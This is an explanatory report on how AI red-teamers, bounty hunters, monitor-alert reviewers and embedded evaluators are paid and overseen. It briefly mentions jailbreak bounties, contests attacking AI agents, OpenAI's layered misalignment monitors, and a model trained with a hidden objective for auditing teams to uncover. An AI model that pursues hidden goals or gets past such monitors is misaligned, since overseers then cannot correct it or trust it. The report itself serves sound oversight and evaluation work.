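OpenAI set up a Red Teaming Network in 2023 to call on outside experts when needed. It told applicants that they might work as little as five to ten hours a year and that projects often involved confidentiality agreements. It promised to pay them but published no rate.

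Anthropic paid most of its crowd workers a piece rate, so weak attacks earned as much as clever ones. About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Paying only for successful attacks would have been difficult because people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Welfare matters in this job because testers may spend hours reading violent or abusive text. Anthropic warned its crowd workers about the content, let them choose topics they could tolerate and asked how they felt afterwards. By contrast, TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers who labelled disturbing text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour and had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama disputed both figures. It offered counselling, but workers said that productivity demands left them little chance to use it.

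No developer appears to publish the workload or targets of its own testers.

### Paying for failures

A bonus for each error caught works poorly in routine review, partly because a reviewer has to wait for errors to arrive. Testers can create their own chances. Suppose a tester could earn $100 an hour elsewhere and needs T hours, on average, to find a failure that qualifies for a bounty. Searching is worthwhile if

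bounty ≥ $100 × T.

The table shows the smallest bounty that meets this condition and the chance that a tester who searches for 40 hours earns nothing, assuming that failures turn up at random.

| Average hours per failure | Bounty | Chance of earning nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,000 | 14% |
| 100 | $10,000 | 67% |
| 500 | $50,000 | 92% |

The employer pays about $100 per hour of searching in every row, because it pays larger bounties less often. Making the system safer therefore leaves the employer's hourly cost unchanged but moves risk onto the tester. A skilled person who needs a regular income will rarely accept a 92% chance of earning nothing that week.

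Anthropic's bounty hunters spent 3,000 hours trying to get past a new safeguard, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. At $100 an hour, that work would have cost $300,000. At that rate, a $15,000 bounty is enough only if a success takes 150 hours or less, so many participants probably had other motives, such as curiosity or reputation. Those motives may not last through a second year of finding nothing. For long searches of a system that is already hard to break, hourly pay with a bounty on top is better than a bounty alone.

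Where failures are common, prizes produce a lot of effort. In 2025, the testing company Gray Swan ran a month-long contest with the UK AI Security Institute in which nearly 2,000 people attacked AI agents for a share of $171,800. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded, so the prize money came to less than $3 per success. Someone then had to work out how many different weaknesses these successes represented.

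### Why curl stopped paying for reports

Sorting through reports can be a bigger burden than paying for them. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, started paying for reports of security flaws in 2019. Participants found 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and received more than $100,000 in total. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, closed the scheme at the end of January 2026 because so many people were sending in worthless reports, often written with AI.

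More than 15% of reports used to identify real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did. Stenberg wrote that three or four people usually examined each report, for between half an hour and three hours. Even if three people spend only half an hour each, the team works 10 hours for each real vulnerability when 15% of reports are real, and 30 hours when 5% are.

The average reward was about $1,150, so a report with a 1% chance of being right was worth about $11.50 to a sender who could produce it with a chatbot in minutes. A refundable deposit of about $12, which the sender would lose for reporting an invented flaw, would make such reports unprofitable. But it would also put off newcomers and people who can't easily send money abroad, and maintainers would have to decide which wrong reports were honest mistakes. Removing the reward was simpler, but it ended the pay of people who had been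 sending good reports.

AI-written reports have since improved from "mostly slop" to high quality, according to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Because the models improved around the time curl closed its bounty, curl's experience can't show how much ending the payments helped.

### Anthropic's ledger of AI-found flaws

Good reports can also arrive faster than people can deal with them. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software for flaws, reports them to the maintainers, and keeps a public ledger of these reports.

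VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, tracked the ledger over time. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) adds the results of outside review. Together they give this picture:

| | Late August to early September | 2 November | Increase |
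|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 26,153 | 37,966 | 11,813 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 5,008 | 6,376 | 1,368 |
| Confirmed as valid | 4,576 | 6,009 | 1,433 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | 15 |

The models produced candidate findings more than eight times as fast as outside reviewers checked them. At the reviewers' pace, checking the remaining 31,590 would take over four years, even if the models found nothing more. Anthropic acknowledged in October that its human capacity to validate findings was the bottleneck.

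The 217 fixes in the ledger are a poor measure of the whole project, though VulnCheck calls them "a staggering failure". Most of the candidates had not yet reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. VulnCheck itself counted 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products.

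The share of checked candidates that reviewers confirmed as valid rose from 91.4% to 94.2%. VulnCheck asks how it could rise while duplicates and withdrawn findings were also increasing. Duplicates explain part of the rise, because a flaw can be real even if someone else reported it first. But the number of confirmed flaws grew by 65 more than the number of checked candidates, so Anthropic or its reviewers must also have reclassified some earlier cases. People have checked only a sixth of the candidates, so the 94.2% would be a fair estimate for the rest only if the checked ones were typical.

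In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which offers free scans to open-source projects that sign up. VulnCheck argues that this moves the checking to maintainers. It reports that curl's maintainers had decided 19 of 34 published reports were not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and not yet assessed nine. A rejected report may still describe an ordinary bug, so these figures don't directly contradict the 94.2%, but they show how much finders and maintainers can differ on which reports are useful.

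An employer that pays testers for the failures they find should first budget for checking their reports and fixing the flaws. It could pay a little extra for a report that includes a working demonstration and a suggested fix, since both save time for whoever handles the report next. Holding back the whole reward until somebody fixes the flaw would be unfair, because the tester doesn't control the repair team.

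### Neglected areas and unreported gaps

Bounties draw testers to failures that are easy to find or impressive to describe. A tester who could make a chatbot say something outrageous in an hour has little reason to spend a week checking whether an agent handles refunds correctly. A higher bounty for refund failures would help if it were set correctly, but nobody knows how hard those failures are to find, so it is simpler to assign someone to the area and pay them by the hour.

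Paying testers by the hour brings back the problem that arises with reviewers, whose effort is hard to observe. Testers can record what they tried, which version they tested and what they left out, but a reader can't tell from a long log whether they tested carefully or just kept busy.

Planted weaknesses provide better evidence. Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could use the model but couldn't inspect its internal workings or training data, did not. Four teams are too few to estimate general success rates, but the result suggests that an employer should consider whether testers had enough access before blaming their effort.

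A report should also state its gaps. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly act against their developers, plans to publish two reports on its current work inside OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's promise that each will include "questions we couldn't assess". If testers are paid only for the failures they find, they lose money by taking time to write that list, so the employer should pay for it separately.

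### The people who read monitor alerts

Some human checkers investigate failures that software has flagged, such as the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts that OpenAI's monitor of its coding agents produced in five months. OpenAI said in March 2026 that higher-severity cases went to a person within 30 minutes.

A promise like that requires people to be on duty day and night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sickness. If a single post handled all 1,000 alerts, the person on duty would see about two in an eight-hour shift. They would have plenty of time to investigate but might spend most of the shift waiting, so it makes sense to give them other work they can drop immediately.

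By October 2026, people became involved later in the process. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: probes that measure activity inside the model, then a model that reviews the agent's behaviour, an investigative agent, and finally an automated investigation. OpenAI also lists audits of current traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, which resemble the random samples and planted errors that an employer can use to check reviewers.

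This filtering should make real problems more common among the cases investigators see, but they also see the software's conclusions about each case. The employer could hide those conclusions for some cases until the investigator has recorded a view.

As in routine review, pay should not depend on how many alerts someone closes or escalates. An hourly wage suits the job, with planted cases to check performance. The person on duty also needs the authority to stop an agent without asking the team that uses it. OpenAI's two accounts describe how cases reach people, but there are no published figures for their pay.

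### Shares and deadlines

Salaried testers at AI companies often own shares in the company whose products they test. Suppose a tester holds $1 million in shares and finds a flaw that would delay a release. The delay would cut the share price by 2%, costing the tester $20,000. If nobody reports the flaw, there is a 5% chance that it causes a scandal and a 30% fall in the share price, an average loss of $15,000, so a tester who thought only about the shares would not report it.

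Different assumptions could easily reverse this result. If the chance of a scandal were 10%, the tester would lose an average of $30,000 by staying silent, so owning shares would be a reason to speak up. Equity also gives staff a reason to care about the company's long-term reputation, provided they can't sell before the consequences appear. The worst combination is a large shareholding that the tester can sell just after a release. An employer could reduce the problem by paying cash instead of shares to the people who decide whether a model is safe enough, or by making them wait several years to sell.

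Companies can also use equity to discourage former employees from criticising them. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they agreed never to disparage the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice and released former employees from those agreements.

Deadlines put pressure even on testers who own no shares in the company. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test some models, compared with several months for GPT-4. A tester with five days will look for problems that can be found in that time, and a serious problem found on the fourth day is unwelcome to everyone. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that, until recently, outside groups often tested only the final version of a model, shortly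 before its release. It argues that some of the most severe risks can arise much earlier, while a company is using the model internally.

Starting tests earlier would relieve some of this pressure. It would also help to set the minimum testing time before anyone announces a release date, and to require anyone who shortens it to sign the decision.

### The resignations and dismissals of 2026

Testers who think their employer is ignoring a danger can complain internally or leave. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. In response, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

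By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left the company. Digital Market Reports quoted him describing its culture as "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Giving up a well-paid job makes a warning more credible, because most people wouldn't do it for a complaint they didn't believe. But it doesn't show that the warning is correct. Resignations also remove the people most willing to object, so they are a bad substitute for a working complaints procedure.

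OpenAI dismissed three other safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the company reportedly accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter on 8 October, they denied mishandling sensitive information and said the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that they had committed a "significant breach of trust" and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the three had helped investigate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

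Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But if colleagues don't know which conversations with outside testers are allowed, cautious people will stop having any. A company can protect its secrets with less damage if it writes down what staff may share, names someone who can approve exceptions quickly, and has disputed dismissals reviewed by people who don't report to the managers involved.

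### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

In September 2026, leaders of several AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their organisations, which is known as embedded evaluation. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations then signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked that evaluators accept no reward that depends on their findings, have no other significant business with the company and keep editorial control. They also wanted evaluators to have protection from retaliation, funding that would continue after an unfavourable report, and the same level of access as highly privileged employees.

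OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months.

Transluce published the terms of its work with OpenAI in unusual detail. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workspace. Transluce has editorial control, and OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete report. But OpenAI approves the individual staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can report which requests OpenAI refused and whether redactions affected its conclusions.

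These terms fall short of those proposed in the September letter, which Transluce's chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, signed in a personal capacity. The letter would allow only time-limited redactions for a short list of reasons, and Transluce says its access is not "employee-level". The ban on publishing about internal models is a serious limitation if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst risks arise before release.

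Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives it some control over evidence that only its staff can provide.

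Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September. He also says Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later be bought by the company it evaluates has an obvious conflict of interest, even if it has already refused once.

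An evaluator that refuses payment can still depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, which is valuable to a research lab. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a larger assessment in early 2027, and a harsh report could put that at risk. The polluting factories in Gujarat had similar leverage over their auditors until the researchers assigned auditors at random. Longer agreements would reduce this leverage. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

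### Which auditing safeguards are in use

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) draws on independent auditing in other industries. US rules for auditing listed companies are a useful comparison because Congress tightened them in 2002 after large accounting frauds.

| Rule for company auditors | Closest equivalent at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| No fee may depend on the findings | Transluce accepts no fee |
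| A committee of the board appoints and oversees the auditor | A board committee receives Transluce's full report and hears appeals, but the company approves the staff |
| Members of the audit team must wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at the client | OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" |
| The lead auditor must change every five years | None in Transluce's published terms |
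| A public body inspects the auditors' work | None in Transluce's published terms |

The most important gap is that nobody currently inspects the work of AI evaluators. Evidence from accounting suggests that auditors behave differently when somebody may examine their working papers. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Readers can use that description to judge how free the evaluators were, but not how carefully they worked.

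Copying these rules from company auditing has limits, since listed companies still pay their own auditors and accounting scandals still happen. A stronger arrangement would collect a fee from every large AI developer and let an independent body choose and pay the evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports the idea, although nobody has tested it on AI companies.

### Testers for the imaginary team

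Suppose the employer of the 20 reviewers has $100,000 a year for red-teaming. It could spend $80,000 on 800 hours of testing at $100 an hour and keep $20,000 for bounties. It would assign the testers' hours to specific areas, including dull ones, and pay bounties only for kinds of failure that nobody has reported before, which removes the reason to submit the same weakness repeatedly in different words.

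Before the testers start, an engineer hides ten weaknesses in an isolated copy of the system. If the testers find eight of them, along with 24 natural weaknesses, the employer can estimate the total number of natural weaknesses as

24 ÷ 0.8 = 30,

which leaves about six undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because people tend to hide weaknesses they can imagine. A tester who finds only two of the ten may need better access or more time in an area, so the employer should ask about both before questioning the tester's effort.

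The employer also limits the backlog of unrepaired weaknesses. If its engineers can repair three a week, the testers stop looking for new ones whenever more than 12 are waiting and check earlier repairs instead. They still report anything urgent at once. Each repaired weakness goes to the people who write planted errors, so the reviewers learn to recognise it if it returns.
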